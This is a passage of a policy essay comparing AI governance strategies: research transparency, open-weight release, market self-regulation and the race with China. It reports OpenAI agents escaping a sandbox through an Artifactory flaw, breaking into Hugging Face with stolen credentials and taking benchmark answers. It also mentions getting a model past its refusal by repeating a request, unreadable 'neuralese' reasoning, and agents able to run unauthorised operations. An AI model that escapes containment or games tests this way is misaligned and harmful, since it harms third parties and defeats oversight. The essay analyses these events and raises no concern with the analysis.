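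METR had to justify every question in advance by explaining how the answer was relevant to that risk. It could ask whether a company used a particular worrying design, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training process, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months only a very small group within METR could discuss the material. When the group was finally allowed to talk to other experts, those experts raised points the group had not considered. A friend of the researcher who ran the project compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

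In METR's first exercise inside a company, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems and had to avoid hinting to his own manager how it was going. Access has since widened somewhat. In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

Despite the restrictions, METR reached the unflattering conclusion that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, although they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. So auditors can learn important things without total transparency. But their method works less well for dangers they don't already suspect, and the public has to trust them about evidence it can't see. The researcher who ran the project would like total transparency but expects governments to settle for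 something closer to independent auditing.

### Taking the profit out of secret methods

The AI Futures Project also argues that companies would have less reason to race if they couldn't keep their methods secret. Its main example is the temptation to replace a model's written reasoning with "neuralese", which humans cannot read but which might let the model think more effectively. All four companies told METR that they did not use such designs, though any of them might investigate one in case a competitor does.

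Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can develop neuralese for $500 million and will earn an extra $100 million for every month in which no rival has it. If secrecy keeps its rivals a year behind, the company makes $700 million. If they can read its code and copy the design within two months, it loses $300 million, so it has no commercial reason to start. A company that can see its rivals' experiments also doesn't need its own neuralese programme as a precaution. Filtered transparency would not remove these incentives, because auditors would know about the design but competitors wouldn't. The company would keep its year's lead and have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese is safer than it looks.

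One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks this overlooks the advantage of being first. In the example, the company breaks even if its rivals need five months to catch up. That could easily happen, since getting a method to work takes longer than reading about it, and customers may stay with whoever had it first. Companies could also turn to advantages that publication doesn't reveal, such as private training data. The project's researchers want regulators to steer companies towards this kind of progress, because hidden projects can't easily copy it. But competitors would find it just as hard to copy, so companies would again have a reason to race.

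Publication can also speed up research. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The project's researchers accept that companies would have less commercial reason to develop new methods and call this "a feature, not a bug". But they rely on Plan A's separate limits on AI capabilities to keep everyone from advancing faster by using each other's ideas. Without such limits, total transparency might speed up a race.

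Some work in economics supports the general argument. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* within that range. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research in equilibrium but can't keep racing at full speed. If it is in between, either outcome is possible.

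The economists then let firms hide new capabilities for a time *L* before releasing them. If one firm secretly races while the other develops only as fast as safety research advances, the first builds a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* before its rival can respond. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5), a year of secrecy gives a lead equal to six months of full-speed development. The longer firms can hide their progress, the more tempting it is to cheat. This is a good reason to let rivals see how capable each other's systems are, but they could do that without publishing any code.

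More transparency does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that notice a rival's stop only after a delay. Each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the firms trust each other very little, both race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, both might stop at once, but somewhat faster detection can prevent this, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection makes early stopping possible again. A government that opened up AI research only slightly could therefore make a race harder to stop.

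### What publication would give away

Governments can repeal a publication rule, but they can't take back research that has already been published. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* noted that total transparency is in some ways the opposite of securing AI companies against hackers, for which there are also good arguments. Given this uncertainty, the participant preferred a policy that governments could change later. This is a good argument for starting with filtered transparency, since officials could later publish what they had withheld, but companies would meanwhile keep racing for secret methods. The project's main answer is to limit how many new methods anyone discovers, because it expects many to leak under any of its arrangements.

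If methods kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that MIRI estimates, and the leak estimates were right, then after five years a hidden project would need about a fortieth of the compute under total transparency, a thirteenth under filtered transparency and half under algorithmic security. Plan A's limits are meant to keep progress well below that rate. The project's researchers also expect hidden projects to have few chips, since they think governments could trace 98.5% of existing ones, according to Astral Codex Ten.

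Small laboratories are a harder problem. If somebody publishes a method efficient enough to train a superhuman system on modest hardware, tens of thousands of people around the world might be able to use it, and rules about giant data centres wouldn't stop them. One defender of Plan A's approach replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. That makes such a discovery less likely, but a single one would be enough to create the danger. People could also use published methods to improve the open-weight models they already have, which nobody can take back. MIRI's draft addresses both dangers by restricting the research itself, which would require monitoring researchers.

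Total transparency would also shrink the leading country's lead, which 1a3orn puts at perhaps eight months for the United States over China. The United States might keep some of its advantage in chips but would lose most of its advantage in methods. The project's researchers expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the rule, and they say it would help cut AI companies' profits dramatically. However, Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he loved the plan's push for transparency, thezvi reports.

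A commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* doubted that companies or states would accept total transparency and expected companies to obstruct it, dodge it and cheat. One of the project's researchers replied that Plan A could work without it and that filtered transparency would also fit the plan. This flexibility makes Plan A easier to adopt, but it also suggests that total transparency would be among the first things the plan's supporters gave up in a negotiation, and that most of its effect on the race would be lost as a result.

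### The conditions for total transparency

Rivals will coordinate only if publication makes winning less valuable. In the low-danger game, with the other numbers unchanged, the prize would have to fall from 100 to about 47 before a developer preferred to hold back when its rival did. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game, and each side could use the public records as evidence that the other was holding back.

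Publication might well halve the prize for an ordinary commercial product. For superintelligence, it might make little difference unless governments also limit the speed of development, if an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. The rivals also have to adopt the rule before it can change the prize, and whoever is ahead has the most to lose by agreeing.

Enforcement depends on complete logs. A company could run experiments on undeclared chips, or its researchers could work out an idea in conversation and leave it unrecorded until they were ready to use it. American and Chinese auditors would have to prevent this while protecting the weights at an otherwise open site. Governments would have to punish the violations that outsiders found, because a company that thinks it is about to win may not mind bad publicity.

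The strategy's most realistic assumption is that outsiders would look for a company's mistakes, since competitors, academics and journalists already have their own reasons to do so. It is more doubtful that officials would act on what they learned, and the US government's reaction to the July 2026 escape gives little reason to expect it. The strategy also depends on companies continuing to test their own models thoroughly, even though competitors could read about every fault.

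## The case for releasing the models to everyone

Total research transparency would let anyone read how a company trained its model, but the company would still control every copy. A company that releases open weights gives copies away, and it can't then monitor how people use them, ban those who misuse them, repair their faults or recall them. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), users can also remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

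Supporters of open weights mostly ask governments to let developers release them. A strict version of the strategy would require every frontier developer to release its weights. The two versions would affect a race quite differently, because a company that is merely allowed to release its models can still keep the best one for itself.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat leading American models on some benchmarks, and officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese models. On 24 July technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August 235 companies had signed it, as Simon Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days even though both sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic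 did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The signatories' main political argument is about power. They write that open weights create competition, which keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also want customers to control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep patient records in the building, and no supplier can withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights.

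On safety, the signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company was slow to notice, had given them an example that month. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories want defenders to have models of comparable ability. They admit that nobody can control released weights or easily trace modified versions, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

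Advocates of open release compare open weights to open-source software, which runs most of the internet and which thousands of programmers inspect for faults. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line and publish a correction. Criminals who find a model's faults useful also won't install a corrected version.

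Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so they gain when customers run their own models. Closed-model companies gain from rules that make open releases harder, which critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks call regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

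The letter is about businesses and American competitiveness, and its signatories don't discuss superintelligence. The arguments about the transition come from older work.

### What openness does to a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect the control problem, which is getting an advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. He was writing about published code and ideas, but most of his reasoning also applies to trained weights.

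If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Bostrom imagines that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place, perhaps to someone less careful. It would also lose first place if it used a safe version of its AI that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

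The more developers there are, the more likely it also is that at least one is reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 10% chance of being willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is then 19% with two developers, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty.

On the political problem, Bostrom thinks openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the future. He quotes Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". But openness would not necessarily spread power evenly. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most compute will lead, and most compute belongs to rich companies and countries. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to everyone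 else's published work and win.

Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would keep each other in check, as some people hope. He points out that competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Systems built from the same code may also share its flaws. This objection is stronger for open weights than for published research, because thousands of apparently different AI assistants could be lightly modified copies of one model.

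Bostrom tentatively concludes that developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, but that openness about code and science could increase existential risk if it continues into the last stage of the race. Developers could be open early and close later, but then their early openness would not be a credible promise to share advanced AI. Open weights have the same weakness, because a company can't take back a model it has released but can withhold the next one. Meta signed the letter, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed Meta's Muse Spark model as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba, which had released many open models, was also offering Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

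Compulsory release would remove that choice, and it might also make the race less intense. Giving rivals a finished model would probably reduce the reward for winning more than letting them read the research would. Bostrom notes that companies may invest less when they can't profit exclusively from their inventions, which in this case could slow development.

But a company could delay the release while using the model for its own research, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. The model behind the July escape was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). To prevent this kind of private use, governments would have to make companies publish the weights of internal models too, including experimental ones with no working safeguards.

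### How far open models trail

Researchers estimate the gap by matching a new open model with a closed one that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. The overall figures below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The cyber figures, which measure hacking skill, come from Epoch AI and AISI.

| Published | Measured by | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
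| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated company network had no active defenders. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind.

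Test scores may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) cautions that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The lag is also measured from the closed model's public release, so it leaves out whatever companies are using internally. Even so, a four-month lead is shorter than the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. The leading company also has rivals with closed models, some of which are probably closer behind it than the open models are.

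Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, a long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with a leading Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and an older Claude model $12.50 on short tasks that both solved every time.

### Whether access helps the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed d/acc, the best-known philosophy of decentralised defence. The name combines "decentralised and democratic" with "differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help anyone cause harm, provided that they don't give more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which people carry air testers that can detect the new virus after a software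 update. Filters clean the air indoors, any modern medical facility can make the vaccine within weeks from published instructions, and the outbreak dies out without a lockdown.

Buterin does not think access alone favours defenders. He criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He argues that where attacking is easier than defending, spreading power leaves everyone at constant risk of catastrophe, or of a ruler who takes over by promising protection. He wants people to build defences deliberately. One of his suggestions is to make computer owners liable if an AI hacks their machines and uses them to cause a disaster. This would give many people a reason to improve their security.

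He would even accept a kind of pause if AI became dangerous quickly and liability was not enough. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week, which would let the world cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Consumer computers would be exempt, so people could keep running small open models during the pause, including any that had turned out to be dangerous.

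Amodei agrees with much of the open letter but disputes its claim about defenders, using biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2017. If a destructive organism is cheap to make and very expensive to guard against, its release becomes more likely as more people can independently make it. Buterin's imaginary 2042 includes defences against such threats, but nobody has most of them in 2026.

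In computer security the evidence is more mixed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, far too many to do by hand. They first tried a closed Anthropic model, but its guardrails did not distinguish their defensive work from an attack. Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that the staff then contained the attack "very quickly" with GLM-5.2, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

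This is the best single example in favour of open weights, because a publicly available model helped stop agents running on a stronger private one. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one such attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Hugging Face is also an AI company with unusually skilled staff. Closed developers could help defenders by giving approved organisations a less restricted model, but a small organisation under attack may not have time to apply.

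Attackers benefit from open models too. Maintainers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay to attack the Firefox web browser. It used the published fixes to produce one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI, as AISI notes. Organisations need these defences even if governments restrict future releases, because attackers can keep the open models they already have.

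### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers could release models more safely if they had safeguards that users couldn't remove. Most train their models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, and AISI's testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times.

A more durable safeguard would probably have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the released weights, so that fine-tuning had nothing to uncover. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising method. However, a model with no knowledge of virology could still read about it later, and a very capable one might need little help. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk.

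### Public research without public models

The AI Futures Project's plan for public research includes a ban on new advanced open-weight models, because an openly released frontier model would help hidden projects as much as a stolen one.

1a3orn likes the plan's commitment to publishing research but objects strongly to its ban on releasing advanced models. Under the ban, people would have to use these models in data centres that governments can monitor. The plan's supporters expect most of the economy to run on AI, so officials could in principle observe business plans, engineering work and political campaigns. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on a person's computer.

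The AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse if the race continued, and that Plan A would still work without the ban. That concession is hard to apply to the later years of the plan, because the project's researchers also think that securing the weights will probably be necessary once AI systems match top human experts. They could consistently allow open weights until then, but people would most want a model outside any government's control once AI systems reach that level.

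Another participant in the discussion objected more broadly that any group of governments and companies with the power to carry out a plan that protects everyone else can also agree to drop the protection. For example, Washington and Beijing could adopt Plan A without its privacy rules. Open weights are a partial answer, because neither government could easily delete millions of private copies, but they could still restrict the chips needed to run the largest models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, so people would keep some private capability, but not the best.

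### Models far above today's

According to Parikh, a strategy built on defence requires defences to improve faster than attacks, either because AI is more useful for defence or because defenders can spend more on it. It also requires AI to improve slowly enough for people to build the defences in time. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards.

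An intelligence explosion would shorten the time open models take to catch up with closed ones, widen the gap in ability between them, or both. In early 2026, open models were four months behind, a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, which implies progress of about 2 points a month. Suppose that automated research makes progress ten times faster. If open models stay 8 points behind, defenders get about twelve days to prepare instead of four months. If open models instead stay four months behind, the gap grows to 80 points, roughly two and a half times the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. Defenders would still have four months, but whoever owned the closed model might already have the monopoly that open weights were supposed to prevent. Requiring immediate release would avoid the monopoly but leave defenders no time to prepare.

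Amodei would decide whether to release each model individually, with mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable systems, open and closed. This seems reasonable for models near today's level, although the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026. Testers of an open model would have to account for everything users might later add to it, and they couldn't withdraw it if they were wrong. With a superintelligence, they would have to assess attacks that no human has thought of. Someone who fears a monopoly most might still release it, but without knowing whether a defence against such attacks exists.

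## The case for leaving development to the market

Under laissez-faire, the company that builds a model decides whether to release it and how fast to develop the next one. The government enforces the laws on fraud, negligence and defective products that apply to every other business. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer calls this approach "permissionless innovation". According to *Radical Optionality*, he thinks officials should do no more than enforce existing law and help the industry write voluntary standards.

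People take this position for four different reasons. Some think superintelligence is a long way off, or would be much less powerful than predicted. Others think customers, insurers and courts already punish companies for unsafe products. Some mainly distrust regulators, who may end up serving the largest companies or censoring what AI can say. And many politicians fear that restraint would let China take the lead. Politicians often use several of these arguments in one interview, although some of them conflict. For example, if superintelligence is distant or unimpressive, it hardly matters who builds it first.

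### Doubts about superintelligence

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that superintelligence would bring near-omnipotence. According to thezvi, he found *AI 2040* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. He thinks the disagreement comes from deep intuitions, and that each side struggles to believe the other is serious. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander tells the psychologist that the argument for danger doesn't need omniscience. He claims only that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that at some point one will be more intelligent than people. To be dangerous, such a system would only have to outwit the people trying to contain it.

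The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the sceptical view in much more detail, starting with an April 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. Narayanan explained the theory in a July 2026 lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* Researchers build better models, companies turn them into products, and early users work out what the products are good for. Organisations then have to restructure, which takes decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little at first. It took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around the assembly line, with new training and new labour laws.

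Companies have to reorganise to make use of AI, which is a good reason to expect that a better model won't put most lawyers out of work next year. It is a weaker reason to expect safety, because hackers don't face the same delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, but argue that society can build defences against misuse. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive technology. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against licences for AI models and oppose "extraordinary" interventions, which restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden companies for what criminals do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. But they also want governments to spend heavily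 on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

Narayanan said in the lecture that their theory holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 he argued that Anthropic's figures on automated research did not show one coming. Software companies whose AI writes nearly all the code release products moderately faster but still need engineers. He expects the same in research, with humans handling whatever nobody can specify as a task. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks regulating closed research loops without humans would be better than any limit on compute. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, similarly opposes broad limits on using AI to improve AI but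 supports laws against letting AI systems control the development of their successors.

Sources disagree about how close AI is to dramatically accelerating its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 study of two cases in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from Noahpinion, cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step of AI progress costs more than the one before and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. But the same article also reports that an AI system recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research needs much the same mixture of persistence and skill. Ball reports that Anthropic has told investors it may imminently meet its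 own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that society adapts slowly. Their argument is weaker if they also expect AI research to stay slow. Even someone who fully shares their view would still want a rule for what to do if research speeds up.

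### How the market is supposed to work

The argument made by David Sacks, who was President Trump's "AI czar" until March 2026, doesn't depend on superintelligence being far away. In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down, he told them to go ahead and do it. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that they were the frontier and so needed nobody's permission. He added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punished models that behaved unpredictably.

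Suppose a company sells an AI agent that occasionally deletes a customer's files. Customers who hear about it switch to a competitor, and those who lost data sue. The company's insurer raises the premium or insists on better testing. The company spends more on safety as long as another dollar of testing saves it more than a dollar in these losses. Its competitors do the same, and the ones with the most reliable agents can charge more. No official has to understand how the agent works or predict what might go wrong.

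Market pressure for safety works well when accidents are fairly common, visible and small enough for the company to pay for, and when they hurt the people who buy the product. Customers have less reason to pay for protecting strangers. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic added strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that many users complained that the safeguards were too broad, and that keeping the data hurt the company's relations with customers. A competitor with looser safeguards could have won over some of those customers.

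Another problem is that a catastrophe could do more damage than the company responsible could pay for. Suppose, with invented figures for the risk, that a training run has a 1% chance of causing $30 trillion of damage, which makes the expected damage $300 billion. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Shareholders in a company of that size can't lose more than the company is worth, so the same risk costs them at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. They would turn down a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though it would be worth $300 billion to the world.

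If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't change the developers' payoffs. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But the two games at the start already include this in the loss of 100 that each developer suffers in a catastrophe, and in the low-danger game both still race.

In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for near misses, so that AI companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. A company whose AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a disaster would pay for the accident and also for the risk it had taken. If the accident showed that the company had taken a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, the extra damages would be $10 billion. If only one such gamble in ten led to an accident that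 reached a court, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion to have the same deterrent effect. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so they would have to change their approach, or legislators would have to change the law.

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and could refuse to cover training runs they consider too risky. However, insurers set premiums using past losses, which don't exist for superintelligence, and they can go bankrupt. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover a full-scale nuclear accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money beyond what private insurance covered. Compulsory insurance might still improve safety a good deal, but strict supporters of laissez-faire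 would have to count it as a new regulation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sacks argues that the market works by pointing to the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which supporters of a pause cite as a warning. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. It had turned off the filters that stop customers from using the models for serious attacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary program called Artifactory.

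The models found an unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into its servers, and took the answers from its main database. They also entered four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own.

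OpenAI then put strict controls on its research infrastructure, accepting that this would slow its research. It shut down and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part, reported the flaws to Artifactory's maker, and gave Hugging Face's staff access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders. It also promised a technical report and brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. It announced these steps within about a week of identifying its models. Anthropic has since slowed down too, with Amodei saying in late November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

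Sacks sees this as the market at work. He wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in it was "simply good business" for both companies to give up some raw power for reliability. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face sees the break-in as proof that no company working in secret can make AI safe, and that defenders everywhere need access to AI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats it as a warning that hospitals, banks and utilities could be next. Axios also reports that Altman was in Washington that week, pushing for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model.

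Sacks is right that the companies changed their behaviour without waiting for a new law, but they did so after the break-in, which was mild. Customers could not have rejected the prototype beforehand, because OpenAI never planned to sell it. They would have just as little influence over the internal models that could start an intelligence explosion.

The courts have had little influence so far. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A business that works with AI developers every day may well prefer their help to a lawsuit, which is sensible for the business. But if most victims do the same, judges won't get the cases they need to set damages for near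 misses.

The market also depends on information, and the companies decide how much to disclose. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compares the victim's 23-page account with OpenAI's short update. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that American state laws may be ill-equipped for incidents like this one and that the European duty to report them has important limits. Two incidents from May and June 2026, involving the software registry RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, became public only later. Customers can't leave a company over an accident they haven't heard of, so a reporting law would help the market work as Sacks expects.

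### Regulatory capture and censorship

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major ("trunk") carrier. Compliance costs can also protect established companies, even without corruption. If safety audits cost every developer a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a startup with $50 million would spend 40%.

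Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of protection since October 2025. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of an industry body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, that would test AI models before release. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted that it would slow development horribly and end in regulatory capture.

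The proposals companies have made support only part of this argument. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. Townhall objects that if approval depends on a model's size, Anthropic clears the threshold and startups don't. But a startup below the threshold wouldn't need approval, and would face the cost only once it got close to the frontier. The companies most affected would therefore be large challengers such as Meta, which made over $60 billion in profit last year and can afford an audit. Meta's main difficulty would be with open models, since it can't withdraw one that turns out to be unsafe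 after passing the test.

Capture is a more serious worry where the leading companies help to write the standards or choose the inspectors. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It hoped the scale would become the basis of rules for the whole industry (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amodei has also named METR as the kind of group that should inspect AI companies, and Sacks says METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall adds that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more the more harm its models did. That omission is probably the best evidence for the charge of capture, though Amodei also wants the government to be able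 to block dangerous training, including Anthropic's own.

If Anthropic has been trying to capture Washington, it has had little success. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside the company. A proposal can also serve a company's interests and still be right. The government could resolve the question of METR's independence by paying for its own inspectors. Companies that profit from having no rules also lobby. Sacks, who says regulation would hurt startups, is himself a venture capitalist.

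David Sacks also fears censorship. In November 2026, after the Democrats won control of Congress, he predicted a federal AI department that would refuse to approve a model until its developer addressed officials' concerns about "disinformation". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) also describes a bipartisan Senate bill, still under negotiation, that would let the government block unsafe models but allow companies to challenge the decision in federal court. The danger of censorship is real because so many people use AI to find and discuss information. It would be smaller if the law limited officials to specific tests, such as whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and gave them no say over the model's opinions.

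### The lead over China

Most American politicians who oppose restraint do so mainly because of China. On 13 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, warned about China and said companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. Trump said whoever wins AI wins, and attributed warnings about AI to "negative forces". Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also ruled out a moratorium but wanted the federal government to play a much bigger role.

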